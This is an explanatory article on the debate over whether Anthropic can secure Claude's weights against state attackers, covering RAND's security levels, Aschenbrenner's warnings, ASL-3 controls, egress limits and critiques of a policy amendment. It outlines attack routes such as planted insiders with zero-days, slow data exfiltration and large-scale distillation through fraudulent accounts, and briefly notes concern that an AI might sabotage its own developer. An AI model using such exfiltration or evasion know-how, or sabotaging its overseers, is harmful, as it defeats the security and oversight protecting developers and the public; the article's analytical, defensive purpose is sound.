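# The debate over whether Anthropic can protect its model weights from theft by states

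## What theft of model weights means and how protection is measured

Anthropic is an American AI company that sells access to its Claude language models over the internet and keeps their weights secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored as files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model. Since 2024, critics have argued that no leading AI company could keep these files from a state attacker, meaning a government's intelligence or military hackers, or people working for them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that case in a 2024 essay. The debate focused on Anthropic in particular after May 2025, when the company activated protections called ASL-3, and outside ratings of its security followed in December 2026.

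### What a thief would hold

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organization RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work, because they are the product of everything the developer spends on data, algorithms and computing power. The scale of security levels explained below also comes from this report. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and pays only to run the model, which for that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

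According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the layout that determines how the numbers fit together. The architecture may be readable from the stolen files. The thief also needs engineers who can spread a model of several terabytes over many chips and keep it running, which RAND does not list. Finding them could be a real obstacle for a criminal gang. A state with its own AI industry already has such engineers and is more likely to be short of chips, at least if it wants to serve the model to many users at once.

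Anthropic's safeguards would not prevent misuse of a stolen model. Some of them, such as filters that check prompts and answers, run on the company's own servers, so they don't apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. The model is also trained to refuse some requests, but a modest amount of further training can usually undo that. The thief can also train the model further for its own purposes, for instance on intercepted documents or hacking tools.

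The owner also cannot take the files back. By RAND's count, a leading model had leaked irretrievably once, and perhaps twice, by early 2024. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and no public evidence ties either leak to a state. A theft does not give the thief the owner's next model, so the thief has to steal again to keep up as the stolen copy becomes outdated.

### Two other routes to the same abilities

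A state could steal the methods for building models instead of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND work to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. A weight file is useful immediately, without further research, while a training method is useful only once someone with chips, data and engineers applies it. The method can then improve every later model as well.

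Methods are also harder to guard than weights, and a company could lose them even if it kept every weight file secure. Weights can be kept on a few protected servers, whereas a good idea may fit into a few sentences and be known to many employees. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about intelligence gathered from people, including staff who let something slip at a conference or a party.

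Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which copies some of the other model's abilities without a break-in or the theft of its weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese labs, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, distilled Claude without permission. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the accusation.

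By September the numbers were far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven labs based in China. Alibaba ran the biggest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Its system made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and Alibaba used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. Anthropic took these counts from its own systems, and they measure the copier's effort better than what it gained.

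A distiller can copy only what a company serves to it, and only through the company's filters, while someone who steals the weights has the whole model, released or not. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, two models with strong hacking ability that only selected users can reach. Another lab, Zhipu, tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, and gave up after the safeguards degraded its results.

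### How much a theft would gain

A skeptic can reasonably question why a state would steal model weights. Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, which anyone can download and retrain. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its own capability index. On this view, a four-month head start doesn't justify a spy agency risking its agents and best hacking tools when it could wait for open models to catch up.

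A state attacker might well want a model that the public cannot use, though. Anthropic restricts Mythos, and the leading labs have stronger models that they have not released. Open models lag further behind those, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure. Benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose data developers cannot easily train on.

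A lead of a few months can also matter a lot. In hacking, whoever first has a new ability can exploit software flaws before defenders find and fix them. A lead also matters commercially. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

The small lag may itself depend on access to Claude. Anthropic argues that the Chinese labs' rapid advances rest "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The company has an interest in saying so, since it campaigns for export controls on chips. But if it is even partly right, better defenses against distillation would widen the gap and give the labs more reason to want the weights. The skeptic's objection is fairly strong for a model that Anthropic already sells to the general public, but much weaker for a model like Mythos.

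### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND built its scale from published sources and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff members of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes the protections of the levels below it. The table uses the definitions of Nevo and colleagues.

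| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited training, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million |
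| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The SL3 row groups insiders with syndicates, although a disgruntled researcher has a far smaller budget. The researcher starts with access, and Nevo and colleagues judged that robust defense against either costs about the same. The SL4 row covers fairly ordinary espionage operations, of which the top states can run more than 100 a year. The wording is weaker for SL5. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

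The report lists 38 kinds of attack in nine groups:

- running unauthorized code, often through zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker, so that no fix exists when an attacker uses them)
- stealing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example through a forgotten and less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, distillation among them
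- reaching isolated networks, tapping communications or picking up signals that hardware gives off
- physical entry, up to armed break-in and military takeover
- tampering with suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or planting an agent in a job

Strong protection against one group does not make up for weak protection against another. Nevo and colleagues scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, where 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success and 5 means more than 80 percent. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only SL1 protections, so the scores are not odds against Anthropic. Some are now out of date. Distillation got a 2, or a 20 to 40 percent chance, for both crime syndicates and standard state operations, with an asterisk marking it as an attack whose nature could change fast. Two years later, Chinese companies were distilling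 models on an industrial scale.

### Passing SL3 and failing SL4

The scores also determine the level at which most defenses start, which is the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the relevant attack. Planting a job candidate scores 1 for crime syndicates and 3 for standard state operations, so protection against planted hires starts at SL4. Access to many zero-days scores 2 for crime syndicates and 4 for standard state operations.

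A lab that fully meets the SL3 benchmark keeps its weights on a few central servers. Staff can reach them only through a software interface that makes copying hard, sensitive steps need a colleague's approval, and there are two independent layers of security. If an engineer with a grudge tries to copy the weights, the interface should block the attempt and the monitoring team should notice it, as SL3 requires.

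Suppose the same engineer works for a foreign intelligence service that helped her get the job. She is well qualified and spends a year doing good work while telling her handlers which software guards the weights. They choose two zero-days the service already has, one to get through the interface and one to keep the monitoring from detecting the theft. SL3 requires a second layer of protection because an attacker may have one or two methods the defenders did not expect, but here both layers are software and both fail. The attackers then send the files out in small pieces among ordinary traffic. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes take about 23 days.

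At SL4, the same plan would face hardware defenses. RAND treats software assurances as untrustworthy at critical points and calls for four independent layers, monitoring logs protected in hardware, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. Under a physical cap of ten kilobytes per second, the same copy would take more than six years, and a software flaw could not lift the cap. It is unclear whether a lab could operate under such a cap. Some of the experts thought output limits extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

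### How far away SL5 was

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible." The benchmark requires eight independent layers, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material, and a completely isolated network for all weights not in use by customers. The weights in use are the hard part, because a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet. RAND wrote that the critical measures might take "significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop and deploy. It gave the five years as an example, though people often quote it as a forecast. The figure also depends on somebody doing the work, which RAND considered uncertain without outside prompting.

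A company would probably need help from the national security community to build a full SL5 system, according to RAND's report. A later essay by the same authors for the think tank IFP proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. More public evidence might not settle this disagreement soon. Many of the national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone reasoning from public cases will therefore underestimate the threat, and the people who know about the other attacks cannot share their evidence.

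### Anthropic's position in 2023

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, posted in July 2023, a year before the RAND report, calls for protecting frontier models at "levels far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies." Its main concrete proposal is two-party control, under which nobody has standing access to critical systems and anyone who needs to use them must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a reason. The RAND report places a similar measure, multiparty authorization, at SL3.

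In the post, Anthropic also asked governments to treat advanced AI as something like critical infrastructure. Companies could adopt many of the measures voluntarily at first, and governments might later make them compulsory through purchasing rules or regulation. Anthropic said it was still "in the process of implementing" its own recommendations, and that more capable models would need protections beyond them.

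## Aschenbrenner's 2024 warning and the case for government-run security

Anthropic's 2023 post left protection to the companies, though governments might later make some measures compulsory. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that no company could protect its weights alone. OpenAI had fired him that April over what it considered a leak of sensitive information. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then launched the essay series *Situational Awareness* alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The series' security chapter rests partly on past espionage and partly on a forecast that AGI would arrive by about 2027.

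### What spies had already done

Aschenbrenner first cited public cases in which states, and sometimes weaker attackers, had taken over iPhones using only a phone number, infiltrated an atomic weapons program on an isolated network, changed Google's source code and copied 22 million security clearance files from the US government. These attacks happened before AI was anyone's top priority. Once it was, he expected intelligence agencies to spend billions of dollars and perhaps send in special forces.

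Aschenbrenner's evidence about the labs was thinner, and it included no case of a state stealing a leading model's weights. He wrote that the labs could barely stop "scriptkiddies," amateurs who run other people's hacking tools. He documented the security level of only one lab, Google DeepMind, which had rated itself 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. He thought stopping North Korea would take a 3. He also cited the indictment of an engineer accused of copying Google's AI code by pasting it into Apple's Notes app, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading them to his own account. Otherwise, he relied largely on what people in the industry told him and on gossip at San Francisco parties.

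Still, strong spies and weak labs were claims about 2024, and they don't depend on when AGI arrives.

### Why he wanted to start years ahead

The urgency of Aschenbrenner's warning depends on his forecast that later models will be able to do AI research by themselves. He thought a stolen GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods behind it. But if China stole one of these later models, he feared, it could run many copies, each improvement would speed up the next, and the American lead would disappear. Both countries would then race ahead with no time for safety work.

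In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected AGI in three to four years. He argued that protecting weights from a state would require new hardware and redesigned computing clusters, which engineers would need several years to build, test and rebuild. A lab that waited to start this work until AGI was close would have to choose between building a model that China could steal and pausing until its security caught up.

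Aschenbrenner considered protecting research secrets even more urgent, because the labs were already working out the methods that AGI would use. He estimated that better algorithms roughly tripled the value of a given amount of computing power each year. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept those methods secret, an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He predicted that without better security, the labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

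That period ended in June 2026. Epoch AI's four-month average gap between open and closed models is far smaller than the lead he thought secrecy could protect. This fits his prediction of leaks, but the small gap could also result from distillation and good Chinese research. Even *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a Gladstone AI report that mostly sides with Aschenbrenner, credits the Chinese lab DeepSeek with three fairly simple techniques that raised its computing efficiency more than tenfold. If Chinese labs can find such techniques themselves, secrecy helps less than he assumed.

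A later date for AGI would weaken the case for paying for extreme security now but would not eliminate it, since a model like Mythos may be worth stealing for its hacking ability alone.

### What he called for

Aschenbrenner thought private companies could handle ordinary economic espionage if they adopted the habits of secretive trading firms. He also thought China was not yet making its greatest effort, so the labs only had to improve faster than the spying did. For AGI itself he wanted much more:

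- data centers on isolated networks, guarded like the most secure military bases
- the same protection for the computers that run finished models as for those that train them
- researchers working in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave
- approval from several people before anyone runs code
- encryption built into the chips, and close checks on every hardware supplier
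- regular attempts by the National Security Agency (NSA) to break in

A company can't do all of this on its own. It can't imprison people who leak, and it doesn't know what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers. Aschenbrenner quoted an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort, if it made the theft its first priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10 percent. A single anonymous estimate is weak support for a claim so central to the argument, though RAND also thought a company would probably need government help at SL5.

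Aschenbrenner's measures, like SL5, involve isolating the model, which is hard to do while selling access to it online. They therefore suit a model that a government keeps for its own use much better than they suit Claude.

### An estimate from a former Anthropic employee

Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, when it consisted of two people working part-time. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people and planned to double. In a talk that month, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish 2024), he guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. He was an outsider by then and did not rate Anthropic separately. SL2 is enough to stop a capable lone hacker, so if Ladish was right, Aschenbrenner's line about amateurs was an exaggeration.

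The two men agreed about the threat from states. Ladish thought top intelligence services could already steal the weights and expected that some had. He cited RAND's estimate that reaching SL5 would take perhaps five years, but said he didn't know enough to judge it. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that didn't, so he expected commercial incentives to get labs only to SL3 or, in some cases, SL4.

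He still called this one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because it needs no new fundamental science. Phones, for example, already have separate security chips that protect secrets even after a hacker takes over the main system, and engineers could develop something similar for model weights.

Ladish wanted a public-private partnership. Governments have the best attackers, and a lab can't know whether it has reached SL5 until attackers that good have tried to break in. Governments can also screen staff in ways that employment law forbids for companies. Companies have better defenders, pay them more and understand their own systems. Ladish admitted that he had no clear plan for the partnership and did not rule out partial nationalization.

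### How far the government would step in

People who want "government involvement" can mean quite different things.

| Proposal | Who builds the models | Who protects the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements | Private labs | Each lab, to a standard set in law |
| Partnership | Private labs | The labs, with classified threat information, testers and staff from the government |
| Joint project | Labs and government together | Intelligence and defense agencies |
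| Nationalization | The government | The government |

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted a joint project, "some form of government AGI project", by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Buteau points out in *Situational Awareness Is the AI Acceleration Thesis in One Place* that he did not necessarily mean literal nationalization. When Dubach (2026) checked the political forecast in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, little of it had come true. The labs had not merged and Congress had not supplied trillions of dollars, though some of the deadlines had not yet passed.

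Full nationalization has had supporters inside the labs. When Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI visited one lab, a researcher took him aside and urged him to recommend nationalization to the government.

A partnership is the easiest of these options to start. In April 2025, when the labs were getting no regular threat intelligence from the government, Harris and Harris recommended regular briefings, faster declassification and NSA help for every leading lab. A partnership leaves each company free to ignore the advice, whereas a legal standard would bind them all, so no company would be at a disadvantage for spending more on security than a competitor. Testing labs against a legal standard set at SL5 would still require government hackers, for the reason Ladish gave.

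### What Gladstone's interviews found

Harris and Harris spent a year working out how the United States could secure a national superintelligence project. They interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence officers, former state hackers, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data center with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack it. Most interviewees are anonymous, and Harris and Harris blacked out many passages of their report, so readers can't check its central claim that foreign agents have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab.

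In his testimony, a former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that had gone unfixed for months. One could give a user access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He didn't know whether OpenAI had since fixed them, and his account covers only one company at one time.

An expert who often works with the labs thought SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment." On that estimate, a lab that began in April 2025 would reach SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. SL5 would almost certainly need new data centers, because builders can't easily add shielding against leaked radio signals to finished ones.

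Several of the weaknesses would remain if the government took over. Every server has a small management chip that works even when the machine is off, and a single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of these chips. A spy who tampered with them could reach a public project as easily as a private one. A former special forces operator described an attack costing about $20,000 that could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months or more. Harris and Harris connect such sabotage with theft, because a lab in a race would have to move its work and weights to a less secure site.

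Most of the energy, defense and security specialists the authors asked, including some in government, did not think the government would run such a project well from day to day. The authors would limit the government's role to high-level supervision and close oversight of security, control of the AI and the chain of command, which supports government-run security but not government-run research.

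### Governments lose secrets too

The 22 million clearance files on Aschenbrenner's list were stolen from a government agency, so the theft shows how badly a government can guard its own secrets as well as how good foreign spies are. Ladish added the example of the F-35 fighter, whose design work cost more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers broke into some of its less secure contractors and used that access to reach others. Hackers could get into a joint project with several labs, cloud companies and chip suppliers the same way.

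In a newer example, Senator Mark Warner said at a hearing on June 11, 2026, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and US Cyber Command. The official page for the hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), does not list Rudd among the four witnesses, so the public has only Warner's version of what Rudd said.

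An unnamed official gave a milder version in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that in a joint test by Anthropic and intelligence agencies, Mythos found certain flaws within hours but did not necessarily exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that nobody should take Warner's line literally. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Warner had been arguing for compulsory testing of new models, not discussing government-run security.

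Two security specialists questioned the alarm about Mythos in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026). Jake Williams pointed out that an attacker must get onto a classified network before any flaw there is useful. Adrian Sanabria said he had seen no evidence that Mythos could find significant flaws without an expert directing it. These points offer little reassurance about a state attacker, which employs experts and may already have an insider on the network. They also don't cast doubt on the model's general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos substantially better at hacking than any model it had tested before, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

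Even the milder version suggests that classifying a system does not make it safe. Supporters of a government project can reply that many of these systems are old and hard to update, while a new facility could start with better software. Aschenbrenner conceded that the government's record was imperfect but argued that nobody else has the legal powers, guards and knowledge of foreign spying that the job requires. That is a good argument for involving the government, but the thefts of F-35 data and clearance files weigh against leaving the whole job to it.

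### Strict secrecy slows research

Isolated rooms, background checks and extra approvals take up researchers' time and would shrink the pool of people a lab can employ. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of his lab's researchers were born abroad, many of them in China. Harris and Harris wrote that Chinese intelligence puts pressure on people through relatives at home, so a strict project would have to exclude or closely watch some of its best staff. They considered falling behind because of clumsy security just as bad as falling behind because of theft, and they wanted the government to help pay for tools that make secure work less cumbersome.

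Aschenbrenner answered that it is better to progress at 90 percent of full speed than to lose the whole lead to spies. He added that a sudden security crackdown later would slow research far more than tightening security gradually from the start.

The argument depends heavily on the 90 percent figure, which was an illustration. At 90 percent speed, a lab loses about five weeks of progress a year, so the four-month gap could last for a while. At two-thirds speed, it loses four months a year, and a Chinese lab that kept its own pace would catch up in one year without stealing anything. Nobody in this debate has measured which figure is closer to the real slowdown.

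### One project concentrates power

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concluded that merging all Western AGI work into one project would probably do more harm than good, though it was very unsure. It argued that a single project would have no rival with the skill and motive to expose its abuses. The project would also be close to the government, and a small group could use it to seize lasting control.

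They also doubted that one project would be safer from China. It would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each, but it would be a more tempting target and might be attacked earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several separate labs. They thought centralization was more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, the attacker that supporters of a joint project worry about most.

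Harris and Harris also worry about concentrated power, but they consider a superintelligence controlled by Xi Jinping the most dangerous outcome. They would build checks into an American project from the start, borrowing from the rules for nuclear weapons, with several people approving major decisions and elected officials in charge. Forethought answers that a project could drop such rules once it became powerful enough, whereas competitors would remain as a check.

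The objection applies to a single project, but government-run security doesn't require one. Forethought's authors suggest that the government could provide strong security to several labs or require it by law. They add that they are not security experts and could be wrong about whether this would work. Ladish favored centralization because he expected security at some companies to stay weak even under a common rule.

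## Anthropic's 2025 security standard and the dispute over whom it stops

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it activated stricter protections called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models grow more capable, required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. One part of the standard covers misuse of Claude through Anthropic's own service, and the other, the ASL-3 Security Standard, covers theft of the model weights.

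### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." These attackers include activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, some Anthropic employees, and state hackers who use broad techniques against many targets at once.

The standard does not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with new combinations of attacks or through a compromised employee. It also excludes roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can use zero-days. So Anthropic never claimed that ASL-3 would stop the attackers Aschenbrenner had warned about, whom RAND assigns to SL4 and SL5.

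Anthropic excluded these groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state that already employs weapons scientists gains little from a model that can help a beginner. The policy also required Anthropic to check that a model fell well short of giving substantial help to state weapons programs or dramatically speeding up AI research. It set no such threshold for hacking, which Anthropic promised only to keep assessing, so excluding states that wanted Claude for hacking was harder to justify.

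### How the main controls work

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the most important of more than 100 new controls. One is the two-party control that the company had proposed in 2023, under which a coworker must approve an employee's request for access to the weights. The employee must also log in with a physical security key, so a criminal who steals a password still lacks the key and the approval. The control protects less against a dishonest employee whose job requires the weights, because a coworker has good reason to approve the request.

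Anthropic also lets staff computers run only software on an approved list. If an employee opens an infected attachment, the malware should fail to start. Anthropic claims only that the list, combined with monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware." A state attacker could exploit a zero-day vulnerability in one of the approved programs instead.

Changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviews and cryptographic signatures, and decoy systems help expose intruders. Anthropic acknowledges that most of this is standard practice at security-conscious companies. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the policy's expected range of 5 to 10 percent.

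### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic considers the egress limit the more unusual control. It caps how fast data can leave the computing clusters that hold the weights, and it takes advantage of the size of the files. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights are far bigger than most things people try to protect, such as emails or source code, and that this might make them much easier to secure.

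Suppose a weight file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it out in about 2.2 hours, easily overnight. At 10 megabits per second, copying it would take about 9 days, which gives the security team more than a week to notice the traffic and block it. These numbers are illustrative, and Anthropic keeps its real ones secret.

The cap only slows a theft, and a patient state may be able to wait. In the same example, a thief who used a tenth of the permitted rate would need about three months, but the traffic would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary activity. A cap on network traffic also would not stop someone with physical access to the machines from copying the files to a drive and carrying it out of the building.

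Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" when it announced ASL-3. It expected "over time" to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that it had not yet done so. It added that it might eventually have to move the weights to isolated networks, and called the limits a step toward that.

### The change eight days before the release

On May 14, Anthropic amended a footnote about insiders. The older wording comes from the March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

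| | March 31, 2025 | May 14, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders covered | Most insider risk | Insiders who can't get even temporary access to systems that process model weights |
| Insiders left out | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Anyone who has such access or can request it, and all state-compromised insiders |

Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" by their access to the weights rather than their skill, so the term includes any engineer who works with them. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an engineer with a grudge from copying the weights. Under the new footnote, Anthropic no longer promised this, although the engineer would still need a colleague's approval to reach the weights.

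Anthropic (2026) describes the amendment as a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates. In the policy's changelog, the company said that the weapons risk it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one by tricking Claude into dropping its safeguards than by theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights, it said, hardly change that risk. ASL-3 also applies to models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, but for those models Anthropic was mainly worried that the AI itself would sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft.

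### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, objected the day after the release, writing in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. He suspected that Anthropic's security had failed to meet the old standard, since he saw no other obvious reason to change it. If so, the company might have been breaking its own policy before May 14, because the policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it.

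He had no direct evidence of a breach, and he listed several innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or it might have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed. Part of his complaint was that outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was true.

Greenblatt also doubted that the change was small. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights. He guessed that it might mean any system that gives an employee more than a tightly restricted interface to the weights. If so, the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff.

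He argued that this would also weaken the promise about criminals, because gangs often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. Two-party control partly addresses this risk, since a hacked account still needs someone else's approval. But the gang may only have to wait until the employee makes a legitimate request.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, replied to the post with a partial defense. He wrote that a company may understand a risk much better as it gets closer, and may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. He valued voluntary policies less as commitments than as a record of how companies think about the tradeoffs. Greenblatt answered that outsiders need time to criticize a policy before it takes effect, so a company should not substantially weaken one just as it starts to apply. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic and suggested a public comment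 period before changes.

The stakes for Opus 4 itself were low. Greenblatt agreed that a period of weaker security for that model wasn't a big deal, and he thought other companies had made worse security commitments. He also credited Anthropic with publishing and explaining its changes, so the word "quietly" is a little harsh. But Anthropic's stated reasons don't explain the timing, because they would have applied just as well in March, when the company published the stronger promise.

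### How long ASL-3 has to suffice

Greenblatt was more worried about later models. A model that needs ASL-3 keeps the same security requirement until a successor reaches one of the thresholds for ASL-4. The policy set these requirements:

| What the model can do | Security required |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 |
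| Substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states | Probably ASL-4 |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress, to about two years' worth in one year | At least ASL-4 |

Greenblatt guessed that a model just able to replace a junior researcher would make AI research about 1.5 times faster. He thought Anthropic might not require ASL-4 security until a model made research about five times faster. A less careful company or a hostile state could steal a model between those two levels and use it to speed up its own research. He therefore wanted the junior-researcher threshold to trigger ASL-4 security.

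Anthropic's point about sabotage doesn't answer this argument, because a thief could put a stolen copy to work even if the AI might well sabotage the company that built it. Greenblatt was "somewhat sympathetic" to Anthropic's reasoning about amateur weapon makers, and the company has the better case on that point. His objection is stronger for AI research, because the weights become more valuable to a state long before the policy requires Anthropic to defend them against states.

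He added that even ASL-4 would not withstand a high-effort attack by a state. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that ASL-4 security "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries." Nobody could check either statement, because Anthropic had not yet specified what ASL-4 involved. Both could be true if ASL-4 stopped a state's ordinary espionage but not its top-priority operations, which is the distinction RAND draws between SL4 and SL5. Anthropic conceded that dramatically faster AI research might require stricter security than ASL-4.

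### Whether state-proof security is realistic

In an earlier online discussion, Greenblatt had said he thought labs would need "state-proof" protection once AI made AI research ten times faster. He meant that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. A "top-priority" effort was one of the three cyberattacks China cared about most that year. He thought SL5 roughly matched his definition.

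A pseudonymous commenter, jbash, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody could expect to protect a file in use that well for two years. If such security was possible at all, jbash thought, it would effectively shut a company down and hand its position to a competitor that didn't bother. In jbash's experience, organizations often asked for high assurance, refused the measures it required, then adopted something far weaker and called it equivalent. Preparing for the aftermath of a theft seemed more sensible to jbash, though companies might resist that too, since it would mean admitting that their defenses would probably fail.

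Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes the other side in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He agrees that stopping states is extremely hard, since an attacker has many ways in and needs only one to work. But he thinks the effort is sometimes worth it, and that weights are a particularly good thing to protect.

The objection about files in use is weaker for a model that a lab keeps for its own research, although the researchers would still need to work with it. Greenblatt's target leaves a 10 to 20 percent chance of theft. That is close to the 10 percent figure given by Aschenbrenner's anonymous expert, who thought only something like a government project could get the chance any lower. If that expert was right, a company acting alone would probably miss Greenblatt's target.

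### Weights on other companies' computers

Anthropic doesn't own all the computers that run Claude. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that its weights could be no safer than the cloud companies that host them, and that Anthropic was therefore probably violating its policy. His argument had four steps:

1. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and the promise made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
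2. Amazon and Google offered Claude in so many regions that its weights had to be in many of their ordinary data centers. Microsoft had just announced that it would host Claude too.
3. With a senior executive's backing, a cloud company's own team could get physical access to the machines and alter the access logs.
4. The weights have to be decrypted, at least briefly, while the model runs, so a competent team with the hardware in its hands could extract them.

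For the last step, Habryka pointed to a paper in which Anthropic had described how to protect a model from whoever runs the data center. Most of those measures were not yet standard practice. He thought an attack unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. He also didn't think Anthropic's choice of hosts was especially reckless. He cared whether the policy meant what it appeared to promise.

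Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied without exception wherever the company deployed its models, including the cloud. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. The ASL-3 report requires hosts to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people, protection against insiders and audit logs. According to Habryka, Clinton later told him briefly that the May 14 amendment dealt with his concerns. Unlike Clinton's first reply, this would mean that Anthropic had never promised to stop such a theft.

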